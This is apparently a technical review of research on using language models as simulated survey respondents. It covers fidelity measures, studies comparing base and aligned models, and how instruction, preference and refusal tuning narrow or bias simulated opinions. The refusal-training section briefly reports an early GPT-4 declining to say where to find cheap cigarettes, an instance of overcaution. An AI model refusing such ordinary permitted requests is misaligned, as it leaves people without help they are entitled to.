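| Error in the overall percentage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement for individuals | 60% | 50% | 52% |
| Total variation distance, groups pooled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation distance, each group | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups | 100 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Variance ratio within groups | 0 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Entropy within groups | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.97 bits |
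| Variation explained by group | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Correlation between two such questions | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |

### Opposite verdicts on the same model

Given the same simulated answers, a pollster who checked only the total would approve of the majority model, and someone who wanted to predict individuals would prefer it to the faithful one. A sociologist studying how divided each group is would reject it.

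Real models can behave in a similar way. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. When asked for the probability of each answer, one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, came very close to the overall American distributions. Its average Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, was 0.017, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum. In the same set-up, group typically explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation in simulated answers than in real people's answers. The most extreme case was confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation among Americans and up to 67 percent in simulated answers.

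The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small open model, answer like ten demographic groups in the World Values Survey. The first was to describe the group in the prompt, and the second was to use OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of one group. OpinionGPT came closer than prompting to the response distributions of eight of the ten groups. It also produced more variation than people often show, while prompting produced far too little.

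To compare associations, Williams and colleagues correlated every pair of questions in the human data and in the simulated data, then compared the two sets of correlations. Prompting and OpinionGPT both did poorly on both measures. Prompting reproduced the pattern of the correlations slightly better (0.16 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect), while OpinionGPT came closer to their size, with a root mean square error of 0.64 against 0.68, where 0 is perfect.

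These correlations use group averages, so they show which answers rise and fall together across groups, but not whether the same individuals hold both views. In the two-group example, A has higher averages than B on both policies, among people and in the majority model. The correlations would therefore match perfectly, and the test would not detect the false ideology.

Studies of individual answers have repeatedly found that correlations in simulated answers are too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several of these studies, including one on simulated philosophers. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. They estimated how many independent dimensions the answers to 15 attitude questions contained,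 on a scale from 1 if all the answers moved together to 15 if they were unrelated. The estimate was almost 10 for the real respondents and about 5 for each model.

### What a score has to be compared with

Even a perfect simulation would not get a perfect score, because the human data contain sampling error. The standard error of a percentage is √(p × (1 − p) / n), or about 5 points for 100 members of group A. Two random samples of 100 people from that group would have an average total variation distance of roughly 0.055, so a model at that distance matches the human data as closely as a second survey would. Ahnert and colleagues estimated this limit by repeatedly drawing a third of the respondents. Williams and colleagues split the human sample in half and found that the correlations in the two halves matched almost exactly (0.999), so sampling error explains none of the gap between 0.999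 and 0.16.

Simulated samples have sampling error too, and it can be larger than expected for their size. Doudkin's panels of 500 simulated respondents contained only 57 to 120 different descriptions, because each description listed four traits. Repeated runs with the same description gave nearly the same answers, so the extra respondents added little information.

People are also inconsistent, and someone who chooses "agree" today may choose "neutral" next month without any real change of mind. If people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time, a model that matches 72 percent of their answers does 90 percent as well as they do. Suchecki and Florès mention a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that reached about 90 percent of this human benchmark, but it ranked products by how much people wanted to buy them, which is easier than predicting individuals' answers.

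In classical test theory, an observed answer is X = T + E, where T is the person's stable attitude and E is random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Suchecki and Florès had only one answer per person and could not measure reliability, so they tried assumed values from 1.0 down to 0.5. The traits in the backstory explained 19 percent of the variance in the human answers and about 70 percent in the models' answers. If half the human variance were error, the traits would explain 38 percent of the stable part, still far less than the 70 percent for the models. Human inconsistency therefore does not explain why backstories predict simulated answers so much better than human ones.

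Shuffling the human answers among respondents gives a lower reference point, since it keeps the overall percentages but removes any link with people's backgrounds. In the two-group example, shuffling turns both groups into 50/50 splits, so a model with a total variation distance above 0.10 does worse than chance. Williams and colleagues shuffled each question separately across groups, which reduced the match between correlations to zero. Both of their methods did slightly better than this.

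Simple demographic prediction is a tougher standard. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same traits. It predicted 59 percent of American answers correctly, the same as the best language model. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62 percent. On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 39 percent of answers correctly, while the models predicted between 17 and 28 percent. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) scored 37 models on how well they reproduced the workplace attitudes of Lithuanian employees, using a measure that combined spread, correlations and other properties. The best model scored 0.81, and the same employees' real answers scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that imitates each question's distribution and the correlations between questions,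 scored 0.82 when fitted only to other respondents' answers.

These baselines have an advantage over the language models because they are built from human answers to the same questions they predict. A researcher with a new question has no such answers, so a language model that predicts less accurately than a lookup table could still be useful. But researchers have to establish fidelity on existing questions, and the model's results there give no evidence that it captures more about individuals than the table does.

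### Population Fidelity: which groups resemble each other

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, developed a framework that separates three ways in which simulated groups can differ from real ones on a single question.

Accuracy is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between each real group and its simulated counterpart. Adaptability measures whether the simulated groups differ from each other as much as the real groups do. The researchers compute the distance between every pair of simulated groups, take the median, and divide it by the same median for the real groups. If the ratio is A, the score is the smaller of A and 1/A, so doubling the differences lowers the score as much as halving them. Structure is the rank correlation between the simulated and real pairwise distances, with negative values set to 0. It is high when groups that resemble each other in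 the survey also resemble each other in the simulation. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

In the two-group example, the majority model has an accuracy of 0.6 and an adaptability of 0.20 / 1.00 = 0.2. Structure is undefined because two groups have only one distance between them. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate structure with three invented groups that average 4, 5 and 6 on an attitude scale from 0 to 10. They compare three invented models that all have the correct overall distribution and an accuracy of about 0.93. The first gives every group the same answers and scores 0 overall. The second exaggerates the differences between groups but keeps the groups in order, and scores 0.82. The third swaps the middle and top groups, so it scores 0 because its differences are the right size but belong to the wrong groups.

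The researchers applied the framework to four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They took the groups and prompts from *Machine Bias*, a 2025 study by Julien Boelaert, Samuel Coavoux and colleagues. Country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status defined up to 687 groups in five countries. The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.2 and Muse Glimmer families, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the older Mixtral-8x7B. Counting each model version, question and way of recording answers separately gave 164 results. Some came from versions fine-tuned for Germany or Mexico, but this fine-tuning did not improve the overall score on average.

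The median accuracy score was 0.83, but the median structure score was only 0.06, and structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 results. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because giving every group the average distribution of all groups, much as the group-blind model does, was at least as accurate in 157 of the results.

Researchers often complain that models make groups too similar, and 43 of the 52 results from the newer models before fine-tuning showed this problem. The other nine showed too much difference between groups, and the structure correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of them. Making a model respond more strongly to the backstory would therefore not be enough, because much of the added difference could be between the wrong groups.

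Noise in the survey explains part of the low structure score. The happiness data contain 26,981 respondents, or about 39 per group, so some of the measured differences between real groups are due to chance in sampling, and no model could reproduce them. But Terra scored 0.73 overall on religious attendance, which is possible only with a structure score of at least 0.38, so a model can do much better than 0.06 on that question.

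da Silva and colleagues also scored archived answers from davinci-002, a GPT-3 base model. Terra, an aligned model, had the higher overall score on three of the four questions, and davinci-002 was slightly better on political ideology. Within demographic subgroups, Terra had better structure in 109 of 120 comparisons but better adaptability in only 25. It more often got right which groups were alike, and less often how different they were. The two models also differ in age and in how the researchers queried them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment tuning. It does show that an aligned model can be better than an older base model on one part of fidelity and worse on another.

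### Fidelity in interviews

Free text has no fixed options to count, but the same questions about content, variety and relationships apply. In *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models*, Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) compared interviews with 16 heart failure patients aged 70 or over to 32 interviews with GPT-3.5, all about exercise. The prompts stated each patient's age, sex and illnesses, and whether they lived in a major city or the countryside. One version of the prompt described the person as physically active and another as inactive. The team divided both sets of transcripts into statements and sorted these into 14 themes from health psychology, such as goals, emotion and social influences.

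The same six themes were the most important for the patients and the simulated participants, but the emphasis within them differed. Positive beliefs about the consequences of exercise made up 14 percent of the statements from inactive simulated participants and 4 percent of those from inactive patients. Patients talked about pain, habit and exercising out of boredom, while simulated participants talked about plans and realistic goals. Several simulated participants recited official exercise guidelines almost word for word, including the target of 150 minutes a week. Amirova and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion, meaning correct information that the simulated person would be unlikely to give.

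The simulated participants also all had the same friendly tone, whereas three patients were very friendly, twelve were polite but neutral, and one was hesitant. If "friendly" means the same in both sets, the total variation distance between them is 13/16, or 0.81. Unlike the patients, the simulated participants never wandered off the subject or replied that a question did not apply to them.

Amirova and colleagues adapted the four criteria of Argyle and colleagues to interviews, and GPT-3.5 passed some of them too easily. It met the backward continuity criterion because the simulated participants often listed their age and illnesses in an early reply. It also reproduced differences between active and inactive people, but the 16 patients provided too few statements to test those differences statistically. Forward continuity was only partial, since most patients brought up retirement and the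 model never did, although it had been given their ages. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 was not faithful enough for this research.

The researchers suspected that alignment tuning was partly responsible, since training a model to be helpful could make its characters cheerful and eager to solve problems, and training it to avoid medical misinformation could make them sound like doctors. But the model was also pretrained on a great deal of academic and coaching literature, which is another possible explanation. Without a base model for comparison, the study cannot separate the two.

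### When the model has already seen the results

High scores can also come from memorization, since pretraining data may include published survey results and news reports about them. A model that has learned that half the country favors a policy can reproduce that total even if it has learned nothing about groups A and B.

To test how much a correct total depends on simulating people, Doudkin asked models directly what percentage of the population would choose each option. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for simulated panels whose members ticked options, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. When simulated respondents instead gave a probability for each option, their average error fell to 5.3 points, and they were more accurate than the direct question in four of the nine comparisons. A model can often match a published total without simulating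 anybody, so a good match is poor evidence of simulation.

It is hard to prove that a model has memorized results. Doudkin's models declined to recite the published tables, but they could still have started from remembered figures. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models could recall at most 4.7 percent of their questionnaire items word for word, and that recall was unrelated to the models' scores. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model may have learned the typical answers without the exact wording. Memorization does seem to be related to how well known a questionnaire is. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found stronger signs of it for two widely cited questionnaires, on personality and values, than for two less cited ones.

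A safer approach is to test models on results they cannot have seen. Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election because the Llama and OLMo models they used were released before the survey took place. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses preregistered prospective validation, in which researchers commit to their predictions and analysis before they have the human results. Doudkin calculated results for three narrow demographic groups that appeared in no published table. Using the national percentages as the prediction for each group gave an average error of 7 points, and neither the simulated panels nor the direct question did better. The models' advantage disappeared when there was no published figure to match, although three groups are too few for a firm conclusion.

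A model can still take shortcuts on new data. It can predict a new election from old party loyalties, as GPT-3 probably did for 2020, and a question stops being new once its results appear online. Chen and colleagues point out that memorization should mainly improve the match to overall distributions. It therefore casts more doubt on reported successes than on the failures researchers have found for individuals and groups.

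## 2023: tuned models answer opinion surveys differently, and why

In March 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested nine language models on American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Earlier studies had found that aligned models gave left-leaning answers to political questions, but they had mostly looked at which answer a model favored. Santurkar and colleagues compared whole response distributions. OpenAI's aligned models matched the public less well than its base models did, and the groups they matched best were different from those the base models matched best.

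### Opinion polls for base and aligned models

The researchers built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. The topics range from guns and abortion to automation, and Pew's data show how 60 demographic groups answered. The researchers prompted the model with a question and its lettered options, then took its probability for each letter and rescaled these to sum to 1, leaving out the option to refuse. A model's score for a group is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the group's, so 1 is a perfect match.

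Four of the nine were base models, including OpenAI's davinci, the GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues had used, and AI21 Labs' j1-grande. The other five were aligned models from the same two companies. The table gives scores for six of the nine models, prompted without a backstory.

| Model | Type | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
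| davinci | base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | aligned | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | aligned | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | aligned | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande | base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | aligned | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

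The base models came closest to moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the researchers describe as trained with reinforcement learning, came closest to liberals and people with high incomes. But it represented every ideological group less well than the base model davinci did. The drop was smaller for liberals (about 0.05, from 0.774 to 0.721) than for conservatives (0.09). Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the overall public than any of the nine models was.

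AI21's aligned model changed much less. Its answers were still closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, and Santurkar and colleagues say it behaved much like the base models. But its score fell by 0.020 for conservatives and rose by 0.002 for liberals, a small shift in the same direction as OpenAI's. AI21's models may offer the fairer comparison, because the researchers list the aligned one as a tuned version of j1-grande. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003 on a different model from davinci, so pretraining could explain some of the gap between davinci and text-davinci-003.

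### Near-unanimous answers

On most questions, text-davinci-003 assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option. Its answers implied, for example, that over 99 percent of people approved of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the model was giving only a group's most common answer. To check, they sharpened each ideological group's real distribution with a temperature of 0.001, which put nearly all the probability on that group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers resembled the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. The model behaved much like the majority model in the two-group example, but no backstory specified which group's majority to follow.

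This certainty explains part of the drop in scores. If people split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options, a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most common answer scores 0.67. The model with the higher score has no information about public opinion, while the other has some. The lower scores of text-davinci-003 are therefore good evidence that it lost the variety in people's answers, but weaker evidence that it had learned less about what people think.

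Base models may have benefited from this property of the score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The models tended to choose whichever answer had the label "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform, whatever the question. Such a model will appear to match the groups whose opinions are most evenly spread, which could explain why all the base models in OpinionQA seemed to resemble the same people. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that the models resembled the same people because they had learned from similar internet text.

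Aligned models had about as strong a preference for "A", but their averaged answers varied more from question to question. These answers were still more evenly spread than people's, which seems to conflict with text-davinci-003's near-unanimous answers. Averaging may explain some of the difference, because if a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer but that answer changes with the order, the average is spread across several answers. Santurkar and colleagues also varied the order and report that their results held.

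### How little backstories helped

Default answers are a poor guide to how well a model simulates a particular group, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They stated group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short biographical statement, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever version was closest to the group's real answers. This favors the models, because a researcher without human data could not make that choice.

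Most models moved only modestly closer to the group in the prompt. The improvement was about the same for every group, so a model that had matched liberals better than conservatives usually still did. Each prompt named a single trait, whereas the backstories in the GPT-3 voting study had up to ten. Richer descriptions might have worked better, but the result shows that naming a group is not enough to correct a model's default leanings.

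### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) shows that GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pretraining but much less so after alignment tuning. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. OpenAI measured this on part of MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base and aligned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so tuning changed the model's probabilities without noticeably reducing its accuracy.

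This can happen because a model that always gives the most likely answer is correct more often than one that draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, just as the majority model matched more individuals than the faithful one. Training that rewards correct answers will therefore push the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, so it will no longer reflect uncertainty about the answer. This is harmless for most users, but it would mislead a researcher who reads the probabilities as shares of a population, as in silicon sampling.

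Later tests have given mixed results on whether tuning damages calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and found that the version with DPO was badly calibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that aligned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size. Both papers tested questions with a correct answer, so neither settles how tuning affects opinions. A model can learn to be appropriately confident about facts and still give only one answer to a question that divides the public.

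### The call for untuned models

In *AI and the transformation of social science research* (*Science*, June 2023), Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues called the conflict between studying society's biases and protecting models from them the "scientist-humanist dilemma". Developers were already tuning models for the world that "should be", and Grossmann and colleagues warned that this could undermine the validity of research. They asked for open models and for access to versions that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

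Base models would still underrepresent people who write little online. Grossmann raised a similar concern about language models in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). But access to base models would let researchers identify which errors come from tuning. Tuning can produce errors in at least four ways.

### Instruction tuning: learning from one narrow voice

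Instruction tuning still trains a model to predict text, so a model does best by reproducing the variety in its training examples. If 60 percent of the responses to a question took one side and 40 percent the other, an ideally trained model would also split 60/40 rather than favor the majority further.

The narrowing comes from the training examples. A small number of hired writers produce them under shared guidelines, or other models generate them by imitating such writing. The replies are polite, well organized and informed. Hardly any sound like someone who is bored, resentful or confused by the question, although surveys reach many people like that. The training changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so the new style can carry over to survey questions that were not in the examples.

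If this mechanism is strong, simulated respondents should be too similar to one another, and the errors should be largest for people who write least like the demonstrators. OpinionQA provides only weak evidence of this, because the models compared, davinci and text-davinci-002, also differed in pretraining. Santurkar and colleagues list text-davinci-002 as trained only on written demonstrations. It scored 0.766 for people with postgraduate education and 0.750 for those who had not finished high school, while davinci scored 0.775 for the first group and 0.801 for the second. The two scores were almost equal for text-davinci-001, which is also listed as trained on demonstrations.

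### Preference tuning: sharper probabilities and the judges' opinions

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives an example of why developers do not want a model to copy people too closely. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should be able to recognize it but should not assert it in half of its answers. A researcher simulating a survey about that misconception, however, needs half of the answers to assert it.

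To turn judges' choices into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the share of judges who prefer the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Rearranging gives r₁ − r₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)). This reward gap is zero when judges split evenly and ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405 when they split 60/40.

Training then looks for probabilities p(y) that maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

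Σ p(y) × r(y) − β × Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / p₀(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones. β controls how strongly this movement is penalized, so a small β lets the reward dominate.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the optimum. At the maximum, a small change in any answer's probability brings no further gain once the probabilities have to sum to 1. For each answer this means

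ln p(y) = ln p₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

and taking exponentials gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The new probability is proportional to the base probability p₀ times exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum. The starting model has usually been instruction-tuned, so any variety it lost in that step is already missing from p₀.

On a yes-or-no question, the base model might split 60/40, just like the group it simulates. Suppose the judges also split 60/40 and the reward matches that split exactly, with a gap of ln 1.5. The odds of "yes" after tuning are the base odds times exp(gap/β). At β = 1, they are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69 percent "yes". At β = 0.1, they are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰ = 86.5, or 98.9 percent. The minority falls from 40 percent to about 1 percent, even though the base model and the reward were both accurate. Lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to about 0.09 would have the same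 effect as tuning at β = 0.1.

This mechanism should distort answers most when a clear minority holds a view, and less when opinion is almost evenly divided. If both the base model and the judges split 51/49, the majority rises only to 61 percent at β = 0.1. If both split 80/20, the majority reaches 94 percent even at β = 1.

The effect on differences between groups depends on how the judges treat the backstory. In the earlier example, 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B favor a policy. Judges might apply their own views to every answer, or prefer whatever a typical member of the group would say.

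| Share answering "yes" | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, judges favor "yes" 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98.9% |
| Group B, judges favor "yes" 60/40 regardless of backstory | 40% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Group B, judges favor "no" 60/40 for members of B | 40% | 31% | 1.1% |

If the judges apply their own views, the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to about 1, and both groups end up with the judges' opinion. If they reward answers typical of each group, the gap grows to almost 98 points, and nearly everyone in a group gives its typical answer. The same formula can therefore make groups too similar or too different. In both cases, most of the disagreement within each group disappears.

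The survey answers of text-davinci-003 are consistent with the idea that a tuned model picks up its judges' opinions. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups it matched best resemble the workers described in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody aged 65 or over. They also caution that OpenAI has not published who worked on its commercial models. The base models already matched people over 65 relatively badly, so the choice of judges cannot fully explain the poor match with that group.

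Judges also follow instructions, so their choices may not reflect their own opinions. Lyman and colleagues quote a safety benchmark under which models should be cautious about racial statistics, even correct ones, because such statistics could encourage discrimination. A judge who applies this rule will mark down a blunt but accurate answer regardless of their own opinion.

### Why an accurate record of disagreement can still erase it

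Without the penalty, the outcome would be more extreme. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a case in which 51 percent of judges prefer one answer. That answer gets a slightly higher reward, so a model maximizes its reward by giving it every time. The rewards reflect the 49 percent who disagreed, but maximizing reward depends only on which answer scores higher. Judges often disagree, and the paper cites rates of 23 and 37 percent from two studies with trained labelers.

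The penalty prevents total collapse, but it pulls the model toward its own earlier probabilities, not toward the judges' split. At β = 1, the calculation counts the 60/40 majority twice, once in the base model and once in the reward, and at β = 0.1 it counts the judges' majority ten times. Xiao and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the tuned model reproduces the judges' split only if β = 1 and the starting model has no preference between the answers. They also describe a different penalty, which rewards variety and makes the judges' split the optimum. Even this would not make a model faithful, because the judges are not the population researchers want to simulate.

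*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence about which text is desirable. A small β makes the evidence strong, so the model becomes nearly certain. This makes sense if one answer is right and the judges are imperfect at identifying it. But people disagree on survey questions because they want different things, and no amount of evidence should remove that disagreement.

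The 98.9 percent in the example illustrates the formula and is not an estimate for any real model. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the optimum the formula describes. Judges usually compare whole replies, which differ in length, clarity and tone, and they may never see two one-word answers to a survey question. If they are indifferent between two opinions, the reward gap is zero and the formula leaves the base model's split unchanged at any β.

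The starting probabilities also differ from those in the example. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses from two small models, the starting model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible, because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text. One-word survey answers would avoid this problem, so a result for long replies may not apply to them.

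Some real training could narrow answers more than the formula predicts. If a program marks answers as right or wrong, all correct answers receive the same reward and should keep their relative probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they may not, because the model may be unable to produce the ideal distribution under any setting of its parameters. With a small β, training then favors whichever achievable distribution produces correct answers most often, even if it has lost most of the base model's variety. This prediction is also qualitative, and only stage-by-stage measurements on real models can show how large either effect is.

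### Refusal training: opinions become missing data

Refusal training can bias a survey even when every recorded answer is realistic. Suppose 20 percent of a group would express hostility toward a minority, and the model refuses to give half of those answers but gives all the others. Of 100 simulated respondents, 10 give no answer, 10 express hostility and 80 do not. The recorded share of hostile answers is 10 / 90, or 11 percent. A 10 percent missing rate would not look alarming, but the estimate is little more than half the true value.

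The error is larger for more hostile groups. If 40 percent of a second group is hostile, the same refusals reduce the recorded share to 20 / 80, or 25 percent, and the difference between the groups falls from 20 points to 14. Simulating more respondents would not help, because the model would refuse to give the same kinds of answers. If refusals were unrelated to people's views, they would only make the sample smaller.

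OpenAI trained GPT-4's refusals partly through rewards. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, a second model used written rules to classify each reply, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one or a harmful answer. GPT-4 earned rewards for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. The reward for answering was necessary because tuning could make the model too cautious. An early version declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one gave suggestions along with warnings about smoking. In one test, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. This is clearly better for an assistant, but some people in a representative sample do use toxic language.

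Refusal training does not necessarily affect every survey format. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 assigned only 2.0 percent probability to the refusal option, close to the 1.5 percent of people who chose it. The base model davinci assigned it 13.7 percent, probably because it spread its probability over all the answer letters. Researchers who read only the probabilities of the permitted answers may never notice a refusal, since rescaling removes it from the data. Refusals should matter more in free-form answers, especially on questions about prejudice.

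### The Assistant answers in place of the respondent

Researchers can easily spot and discard survey answers in the Assistant's own voice, but a plain "yes" or "no" that reflects the Assistant's opinion is harder to detect because it looks the same as an answer from the simulated person.

Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B favor a policy, and a model answers half the time as the person in the backstory and half the time as the Assistant, which always favors the policy. Group A's simulated support becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80 percent, and group B's becomes 70 percent. Both groups move toward the Assistant's view, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. Unlike refusals, this error leaves no missing answers. It should also appear on harmless topics if the Assistant has a usual answer.

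If the Assistant plays the person in the backstory, it may make a different error and give the answer that seems most typical of a Republican or a retired teacher, which exaggerates the differences between groups. Lyman and colleagues cite research in which tuning made models easier to steer toward a described person, although RLHF also reduced the variety of their answers. A model that is easier to steer can therefore still have low fidelity, because it can portray a Republican as holding every typical Republican opinion.

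In OpinionQA, describing a group to the base models brought only modest improvements, and none for ada, the smallest of them. Base models have no trained Assistant, so the similarly limited effect of backstories on the tuned models is not necessarily a sign that the Assistant was still answering.

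## 2024 to 2025: conflicting results lead to a matched comparison

In 2024, some researchers who used aligned models as simulated respondents found the answers too uniform and unstable for research, while others found that GPT-4 could predict the results of real experiments. None of these studies could show how much alignment tuning contributed to the failures. In 2025, Lyman and colleagues addressed this by comparing six aligned models with their base versions.

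### ChatGPT's answers to a familiar survey

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, an aligned model, using data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), the survey behind the GPT-3 voting study. They gave the model a second-person description ("You are a…") of each of 7,530 respondents from 2016 and 2020, including age, race, education, income, party and ideology. The model then rated social and political groups on a feeling thermometer, a common survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran each description 30 times.

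For all 11 groups that the ANES also covered, the model's overall average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups were in largely the right order. One standard deviation is a loose standard here, because it is about 20 points. Within subgroups, many averages were 10 to 20 points off. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The model's ratings varied far less than people's, and a low temperature setting was not the cause, because the temperature was 1.

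Bisbee and colleagues showed how this would affect planning for a survey to test whether affective polarization, the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own party and the other one, has grown since 2012. The number of people needed is roughly proportional to (s/d)², where s is the standard deviation of the gap and d is the change to detect. Among the human respondents, d was 7.8 points and s was 31.4, compared with 12.5 and 16.1 in ChatGPT's simulated data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need 129 people based on the human figures but only 16 based on ChatGPT's.

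The missing variation reduces the estimate by a factor of about 3.8, and the exaggerated change reduces it by a further factor of 2.6. With 16 real people, the researcher would detect the real change only about 15 percent of the time. This is a serious problem for piloting, the use that Argyle and colleagues recommended most strongly.

Relationships between traits and attitudes were also unreliable in the simulated data. Bisbee and colleagues ran 22 regressions, one for each group and survey year, to estimate how each trait in the description related to the ratings. In 48 percent of cases, the estimate from the simulated data differed significantly from the human one, and 32 percent of those estimates, or about 15 percent of the total, had the opposite sign. The estimates for ideology were the most accurate. The estimated effect of party was too strong, and the estimates for most other traits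 were less accurate.

The answers also changed over time. The researchers ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model between the last two runs. The June ratings were close to those from April. The July ratings followed the line

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating,

so a rating of 20 in April became 34 on average, while a rating of 80 became 79. Random variation flattens any line of this kind, but the slope for June was 0.93, so randomness explains only a small part of the change. The coldest ratings rose the most, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained the model further against hostility. But the ratings alone cannot show what OpenAI changed. The older version was available only until September 2023, so nobody can now repeat the original analysis on it.

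### Errors that follow no group's views

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, also found too little variation, but explained the errors differently. In a preprint released the year before, Boelaert and colleagues contrasted two existing views. One, "representativity", is that models can reproduce a population's opinions, as Argyle and colleagues had argued for GPT-3. The other, "social bias", is that models favor the opinions of particular groups, such as the liberals and high earners whom text-davinci-003 had matched best. The preprint proposed a third possibility, "machine bias". On each question, a model's answers resembled those of only a small part of society, and that part varied randomly from one question to the next.

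A model whose answers vary little can produce this pattern without leaning toward any social group. Suppose it answers "quite happy" for nearly everyone on one question and "most people cannot be trusted" for nearly everyone on another. On each question, it will most resemble whichever group gives that answer most often, perhaps retired people for happiness and unemployed people for trust.

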